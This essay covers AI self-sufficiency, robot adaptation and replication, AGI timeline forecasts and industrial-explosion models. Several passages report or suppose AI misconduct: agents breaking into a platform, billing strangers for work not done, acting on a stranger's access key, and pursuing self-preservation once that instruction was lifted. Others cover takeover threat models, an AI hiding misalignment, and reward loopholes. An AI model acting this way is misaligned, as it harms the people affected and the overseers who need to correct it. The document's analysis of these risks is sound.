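Brooks asks whether a machine can manage without constant help, leaving aside whether anything matters to it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Brooks remembers someone commenting that AlphaGo had 200 engineers supporting it, while Lee had a cup of coffee. The engineers found processors for the program, managed its software, entered Lee's moves, placed its stones on the board and restarted it when necessary. Because AlphaGo needed so much help, Brooks calls it "a super basket case" and thinks researchers should start with programs that look after their own needs. A Roomba does a little of this when it finds its charger, or signals that its bin is full or that it is stuck and needs help.

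The comparison overstates Lee's independence, since he also depended on farmers, doctors and electricity workers. But he could notice that he was thirsty and get a drink. Many jobs require this ability to notice and meet one's own needs. For example, Brooks's care robot would have to check its battery before lifting an old man out of bed.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software agents could support themselves. Six agents based on language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked online for about twelve weeks. Each use of the model cost money from a limited budget, and an agent that ran out would "die". The first agent initially woke every five minutes, even at night, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. Another agent accepted an access key from a stranger's email and used it to run a command before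 checking who the sender was.

None of the agents earned enough to survive on the initial $600, so Masumori and colleagues began paying an allowance of $15 a day. Around the twelfth week, one agent sold a stranger a book of its essays for $5. The researchers conclude that a model good at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding and solving the problems that matter for its own survival. Other agents had similar trouble when they had to think of a business.

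Part of the problem was that websites required phone numbers and proof that the user was human, so people had to create accounts for the agents. The experiment also lacked a comparison group with nothing at stake, so it can't show whether the threat of "death" made the agents more capable. Partway through, Masumori and colleagues removed an instruction against pursuing self-preservation, and the agents started many more activities of their own afterwards. Removing that instruction may have mattered more than the budget.

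### Adapting to damage, replacing parts and making them

A robot needs several abilities to look after its own body. It can adapt to damage by using the parts that still work, and it can replace a broken part if someone has left a spare within reach. To do without people altogether, it or other machines would also have to make the spares.

Robots have been able to adapt to damage for twenty years. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It could sense its joint angles and its tilt, but it didn't know how its parts fitted together. The process went like this:

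1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. It generated 15 simulated bodies that might explain the result.
3. It looked for a movement whose results those simulations disagreed about most, because trying it would rule out the most wrong answers.
4. After 16 rounds, it took the best simulation and used it to plan a way of walking.

The researchers then removed part of a leg. The robot repeated the process, discovered that one leg was shorter and planned a new way of walking. It had built a world model of its own body by acting, and its models were more accurate than those it built from randomly chosen movements. But after the damage, it considered only changes in the size of its limbs, not in how they were connected.

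*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that adapts to an injury without diagnosing it. Before the robot took a step, a computer simulated millions of ways of walking and kept about 13,000 good ones, arranged by how long each leg touches the ground. After an injury, the robot tries the most promising one and measures how fast it moves. If the result is poor, it lowers its speed estimates for similar ways of walking and tries a different kind. It stops when it finds one that is more than 90 per cent as fast as the highest speed it predicts for any other.

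With one leg missing, the robot moved at 0.04 metres a second using its usual walk and 0.21 using one it found by trial and error. Across four kinds of damage, it typically needed about a minute and eight attempts to find a new walk. It learned this quickly because it had done nearly all of its practice in simulation.

Later robots can keep working after losing more of their bodies. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), Yu, Matthews and colleagues built robots out of legs that each have their own motor, battery and processor. One robot kept moving after amputations that its training hadn't included, and a severed leg can still roll by itself. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes a soft robot wrist that adjusts within seconds to both damage and repairs. Adjusting to repairs matters because a repaired part rarely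 behaves exactly as before.

Replacing parts is at an earlier stage. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) made bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join with magnets. Six modules can form a pyramid-shaped robot, which can pick up a seventh to use as a walking stick and go downhill about two-thirds faster. When a module's battery runs low, it detaches. In one demonstration, the robot dropped its "dead" stick, picked up a new one and walked on within about seven minutes.

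This counts as metabolism under rules that let a robot take in energy and ready-made parts but receive physical help only from robots of the same kind. The modules may have had no outside physical help, but a person steered them from a keyboard throughout, and the robot needed a specially built slope. In 2,000 simulated runs with random movements, the modules never formed the pyramid.

*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) moves from repair to reproduction. It describes a robot of five identical modules that collected five spare ones. The spares folded into a copy of the robot, broke away and moved off. A person again steered the robot while it collected the spares. The process worked once with this body and once with a smaller one, and nobody has tested whether a copy can make another copy.

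Machines can also mend parts instead of replacing them. *VSL-Skin* (2026) describes a robot skin with metal cells that, if they crack, work again after being heated once. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) describes two robot arms that repair another machine. One arm holds an old piece of industrial electronics steady while the other takes out its screws.

None of these robots made a motor, a battery or a chip. *Self-Replicating Language Models* notes that people often misunderstand self-replication as building everything from scratch. Living things don't do this either. People, for example, can't make their own vitamin C and have to get it from foods such as oranges. But oranges grow without factories, and motors and chips have to be manufactured, so a robot that relies on spare parts still depends on the people who make them.

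### If every person died

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a population of AI systems and machines that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. She wrote that to stay running, the systems would have to operate robots that repair power stations and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would eventually need new science too, as the old materials and sources of power ran out.

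Cotra offers this as a clearer milestone than AGI, though she notes that Vitalik Buterin has proposed something similar as a definition of AGI. As a definition, it would require more than any human can do, since nobody could run an industrial economy alone. Whether AI systems meet it also depends on how much of the economy people have handed over to them. Cotra points out that they might have every ability they need and still fail because people had kept control of the power stations. Failing to be self-sufficient is therefore not evidence that a system lacks intelligence.

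Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Cotra debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Yamakawa's study suggests it could take more than a century, but that figure deserves little weight because it comes from asking language models to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies.

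Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee thinks their hands are far worse than human hands, with too little sense of touch and precision. Cotra thinks the software controlling the robots is the bigger problem. The comparisons with people controlling the same robots support her view for most household chores. Lee also concedes that robots with poor hands could do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable enough, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

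Lee's stronger argument is that robots are less durable than human bodies. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. When Lee visited a delivery-robot company six years earlier, its simple boxes on wheels already worked well and seemed ready to spread everywhere. They still haven't, and he suspects that poor reliability, repairs and thin profits slowed them down.

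*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is much more optimistic about growth. It puts the cost of the best humanoids at about $100,000 and calculates that a robot working almost around the clock could earn enough to pay for another in six months, or about $3,800 a week. If the robot broke down every week and each repair cost that much, nothing would be left to buy a second one. The calculation therefore assumes that engineers have solved Lee's problem.

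The number of robots needed also matters. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year. If none wears out, there will be about 10 million after ten years, but reaching 100 million will take more than 13 years. Cotra speaks of millions of robots, which fits her forecast. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, and he doesn't think anyone has the prototype yet.

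Cotra also thinks very intelligent AI might bypass robots of this kind by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines would come much closer to autopoiesis than any metal robot. Lee accepts that they could be built, but thinks they might take decades to develop.

Another dispute is about tacit knowledge, which people have but never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers each know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this work because it is profitable, or that the systems will be able to learn it by reading and experimenting. Lee isn't sure it would be profitable,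 since replacing the workers might not make a factory much faster. Cotra replies that demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them.

Experimenting may be a slow way to recover lost knowledge. A chip takes months to make, and a bad setting early on may go unnoticed until someone tests the finished product. Bad moves showed up sooner in the games that GPT-6 Astra worked out. Training a system on the work while the experts are still there looks more promising than having it experiment later.

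Finally, they disagree about how many people AI would still need just before it became self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly everything, with only thousands of people to fill the gaps. Lee thinks far more people would be needed, perhaps tens of millions, because a robot may do 99 per cent of a job but somebody has to be there for the rest, and the jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, for example, someone has to be there. Lee will therefore watch how many humanoids companies build and how often they break down. He expects cheaper, specialised machines to keep needing a person nearby.

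Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and wants someone to record which tasks people still do across the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations. Without that record, estimates of thousands and of tens of millions are both guesses.

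## If physical skill comes last, what follows for forecasts and safety?

AI systems now prove new theorems but can't reliably load a dishwasher. If physical competence is the last part of general intelligence to arrive, it could come one year after everything else or fifty. So we can't infer from the order alone, as some people do, that AGI must be far off, that thinking machines will go on needing human hands, or that the real danger won't arise until robots are good.

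### "So AGI is far off"

Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can "easily double or triple" their median forecast by changing the definition, according to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong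 records of accurate prediction.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects something similar much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) puts the chance of "AIs that can automate all white-collar work" before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. It also forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

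Metaculus has one question about "weakly general AI", which doesn't require a robot, and another about "general AI", which does. Manifold's copy of the "general AI" criteria specifies a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, which has to be assembled successfully only once. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets a standard that requires far more physical work.

| Milestone | Does it require physical work? | Forecast |
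|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | Probably 2027 |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work | No | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| "Weakly general AI" | No | September 2027 |
| "General AI" | Yes, one model car | November 2030 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Yes, nearly every kind | Plausibly 2031 to 2036 |
| AGI in non-physical occupations, superforecasters | No | 2047 |
| AGI in non-physical occupations, experts | No | 2050 |

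The latest dates in the table belong to a milestone that requires no physical work, so differing views about robots can't explain the biggest disagreement. Different people made these forecasts at different times. Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, a speed-up this large had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

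There is some reason to think the panel's dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, and the median expert's answer was 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. But someone who is right about the next year of software could still be wrong about when AI will master the last few office jobs. Lifland and colleagues also rely heavily on one report.

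The two Metaculus questions better show how much a physical requirement adds, because they come from the same site and have similar numbers of forecasters. In mid-2026 their forecast dates were 38 months apart. "General AI" also has to pass harder tests of conversation and programming, so the model car accounts for only part of the difference. Assembling a model kit largely involves fitting parts tightly together, which robots are worst at, but a system could fail a hundred times before succeeding and still qualify.

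If AGI means AI that can do most physical work, and progress in robotics is slow, it is therefore reasonable to expect AGI to be far off. But someone who sides with Lee over Cotra and thinks self-sufficient AI is decades away can, without contradiction, expect AI to do all office work by 2028.

### "So thinking machines will stay dependent on us"

An AI system without hands needs people to make its chips and repair its power stations. But controlling a robot is an AI research problem, so a system that does AI research better than people might solve it. In a small early example, agents trained the walking policies that won simulated soccer matches.

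Intelligence alone may not be enough for rapid progress in robotics. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) forecasts that the speed of progress will depend on good training data and on how well engineers combine large models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Even very clever researchers would still have to find out how real objects behave when a robot handles them, such as a wet mug in a gripper.

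People could do that work for the AI. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe a period in which AI directs human workers, followed by one in which robots replace them. By an industrial explosion they mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They divide it into three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** Workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do and advises them as they work. It also reorganises factories and coordinates large projects.
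2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines gradually take over physical work, including the work of making more robots.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can reproduce faster, as bacteria do.

The first stage doesn't require better robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could multiply physical output by about ten, by combining a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move into manual jobs. They base the first two factors on evidence that the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm, and that top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. But a top firm may owe some of its lead to better machines, which advice can't supply, and twice as many workers won't produce twice as much if they share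 the same tools.

This stage could also speed up the next one. The workers' cameras would record people doing physical jobs, and Figure's robots did much better in unfamiliar homes after training on recordings of people.

### How fast could robots multiply?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time, the time the robots would take to double in number, by asking how quickly physical capital can pay for more of itself:

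$$T \approx \frac{K}{Y}$$

*K* is the value of the factories and machines, and *Y* is the value they add in a year. In American manufacturing, *Y* is about half of *K*, so *T* is about two years. Factories built in a hurry would cost more, but they could also run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

They also calculate how soon a humanoid could earn back its purchase price, and get about five months, close to the six months in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Including the cost of new factories raises this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year. They give this method less weight, and elsewhere say the first doublings will probably take "on the order of a few years".

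Growth then speeds up, because manufacturers get better at making a product the more of it they make. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can double their number in half the time. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data for robots. From other industries, they guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. If that takes *k* doublings and the first doubling takes *T* years, the total time for all the doublings is

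$$kT + \frac{kT}{2} + \frac{kT}{4} + \dots = 2kT$$

In reality, growth would hit a physical limit before the end of this series. But with *k* = 3 and *T* = 1, the doubling time falls below six days after 18 doublings, which take just under six years. Starting from 100,000 robots, there would then be about 26 billion. If *k* is 1 instead, the whole series takes two years. If *k* is 5 and the first doubling takes three years, it takes thirty. The result depends mostly on *k* and *T*, which nobody has measured.

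Davidson and Hadshar assume that the fastest plausible doubling time is days or weeks, partly because fruit flies can double their numbers in days. They also assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, that no part of the supply chain holds back the rest, and that people don't choose to stop. They call their work a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods.

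In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's interview for Forethought, the researcher Damon Binder reaches a similar figure from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He estimates that an economy with free labour could double about once a year, even with heavy regulation. A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The same criticism applies to Davidson and Hadshar, whose calculations begin after robots have become good enough.

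*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a much lower forecast from experts, who expected the American economy to grow by around 4 per cent a year if AI progressed rapidly, doubling in about 18 years. But in that scenario AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, while a robot factory that runs itself needs machines to do all of them. If machines instantly did 90 per cent of the work of building a house and people did the rest at the usual speed, the house would go up only ten times faster.

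### What would slow them down?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière then suppose that, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly become useful enough for demand to be almost unlimited.

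Making ten million humanoids a year would need about twenty of the largest car factories. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components are reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else used any. Manufacturers could expand, but even with wartime funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

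Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Billions of people do physical work, so these robots would replace few of them. But the estimate assumes that ordinary people run everything, and it mostly leaves out robots that build robots. It therefore covers the years before the loop Davidson and Hadshar describe begins, and doesn't contradict their view of what happens later.

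The need for experiments is another limit. Davidson and Hadshar accept that some technologies might not advance faster until there is more equipment for testing them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by Denain and Anson Ho that predictions about nanotechnology often consider only how capable AI will become and neglect how hard the technology is to build. This is a good reason to be sceptical about the third stage, but a much weaker reason to doubt the first, which uses existing workers and factories.

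It is hard to estimate how much regulation would delay the spread of robots. A government could refuse to license them or ban employers from filming their workers, but Binder thinks competition makes such restraint unstable. Brooks points out that technologies such as electricity in homes and container shipping each took over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. Davidson and Hadshar answer this kind of argument by pointing to solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers doubled about every two years. These facts are compatible, because a product can spread quickly while the world around it takes decades to adapt.

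Machines will therefore probably depend on people for some years, and perhaps decades, after they can do most office work. But this doesn't mean people will be in charge. A company's directors decide what its employees do, even though the company depends on them. Workers who take instructions from an AI system could stop it only if they realised something was wrong and enough of them refused together. They might also be earning more than ever, which could make them less willing to refuse.

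### "So the danger waits for robots"

Many harms don't require robots:

| What the harm requires | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only computers | Breaking into other systems; fraud; propaganda; office workers losing their jobs; an AI system secretly corrupting its successors |
| People who help, knowingly or not | Making a biological weapon with an AI system's advice; a coup that AI plans and people carry out |
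| Capable robots | A care robot dropping a patient; an army with no soldiers who might refuse an order; machines that outlive humanity |

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform and Qwen billed strangers for work it hadn't done, neither of which required a body. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. This was mostly good news, because organisations disclose flaws so that people can fix them, but a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

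Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. Factories couldn't build a humanoid army in that time, so a takeover would have to rely on computers, people and existing machines. Those machines include drones, and Denain and Rivière report that the world made about 16 million of them in 2025. The physical skills that seem likely to come last, such as picking up a cup, are mainly the ones needed for housework and repairs. Many weapons, including drones, can kill people without those skills.

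The argument that AI won't be dangerous until robots are capable does hold in one important case. If an AI system needs people to run its power stations, killing everyone would also destroy the system. A system that plans ahead and has the goal of staying in operation therefore has a reason to wait. Davidson and Hadshar say that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, so slow progress in robotics would give people more time. It would also delay a country that hoped to dominate the world through its industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could still achieve industrial dominance after losing the race to AGI.

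But a terrorist with an AI adviser, or an AI system pursuing a short-term goal, may not care whether the power stations keep running. A system that aims to survive could also seize power and keep people alive to work for it. And the decisive mistake could come well before capable robots do. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher's goals match what people want, and that using a badly aligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If a company did that in 2027 and capable robots arrived in 2032, people would have five years to notice the problem, but the system could be hiding it during that time.

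### What if AGI needs a different algorithm?

Physical skill might also come late because today's kind of AI can never fully acquire it. In that case, a new kind of AI might gain physical skill at the same time as everything else today's AI lacks. Byrnes, whose definition of AGI includes quickly learning to operate unfamiliar robots, expects AGI to need an algorithm more like the brain's. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that what researchers have learned about making language models safe may not apply to such an AGI.

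Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning, which means that it learns a world model, plans with it and judges the results by a reward. On his account, the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch, while older parts, the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the rewards. They make pain bad and food good when a person is hungry, and Byrnes thinks compassion ultimately comes from them too. Programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function themselves, and nobody knows what to write so that the system would care about people. His argument about safety goes like this:

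1. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people write.
2. Imitation makes them fairly likely to interpret instructions as a sensible person would.
3. A brain-like AGI would get its abilities mainly by looking for whatever earns reward. It would find clever solutions that its makers hadn't thought of, and some of these would exploit loopholes in the reward.
4. The good behaviour of language models is therefore weak evidence about how a brain-like AGI would behave.

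Inspecting the system's internal workings might not solve the problem, because the system would keep learning. Its makers would have to keep pausing it to check what had changed, and a less careful competitor could run its own system without these pauses.

Byrnes doesn't think the lack of a body would hold such a system back for long. He cites Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. If some aspect of having a body did matter, programmers could simulate it or connect the system to a robot. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he admits it could be sooner or later. If learning to design a safe reward function takes ten years, it will be too late to start when the algorithm appears.

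The main objection is that language models may get to AGI first. Byrnes says they can't, for example, found a company and, over several years and without human help, build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue. That is still far beyond them, as the fifteen businesses that all lost money suggest. He also holds that, unlike human societies, they can't really work things out beyond what people already know. But in 2026 they solved open problems in mathematics. On the Epoch AI test, models showed little learning from experience in July but some by October. General models also began to control robot arms. If this continues, time spent on a hypothetical algorithm might be better spent on the systems that companies are building.

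This objection is stronger than it was a year ago, but it also weakens step 1. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and the more of a model's ability comes from reward, the less reassuring it is that the model learned by imitation. The OpenAI agents' apparent interest in how their test was scored fits that worry. Language models might also invent the brain-like algorithm themselves, which could bring it sooner than he expects. Research on how to design rewards would therefore be useful on either path. Researchers could test part of his argument now by training copies of the same model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and checking whether safety methods that worked on the first copy still work on the last.
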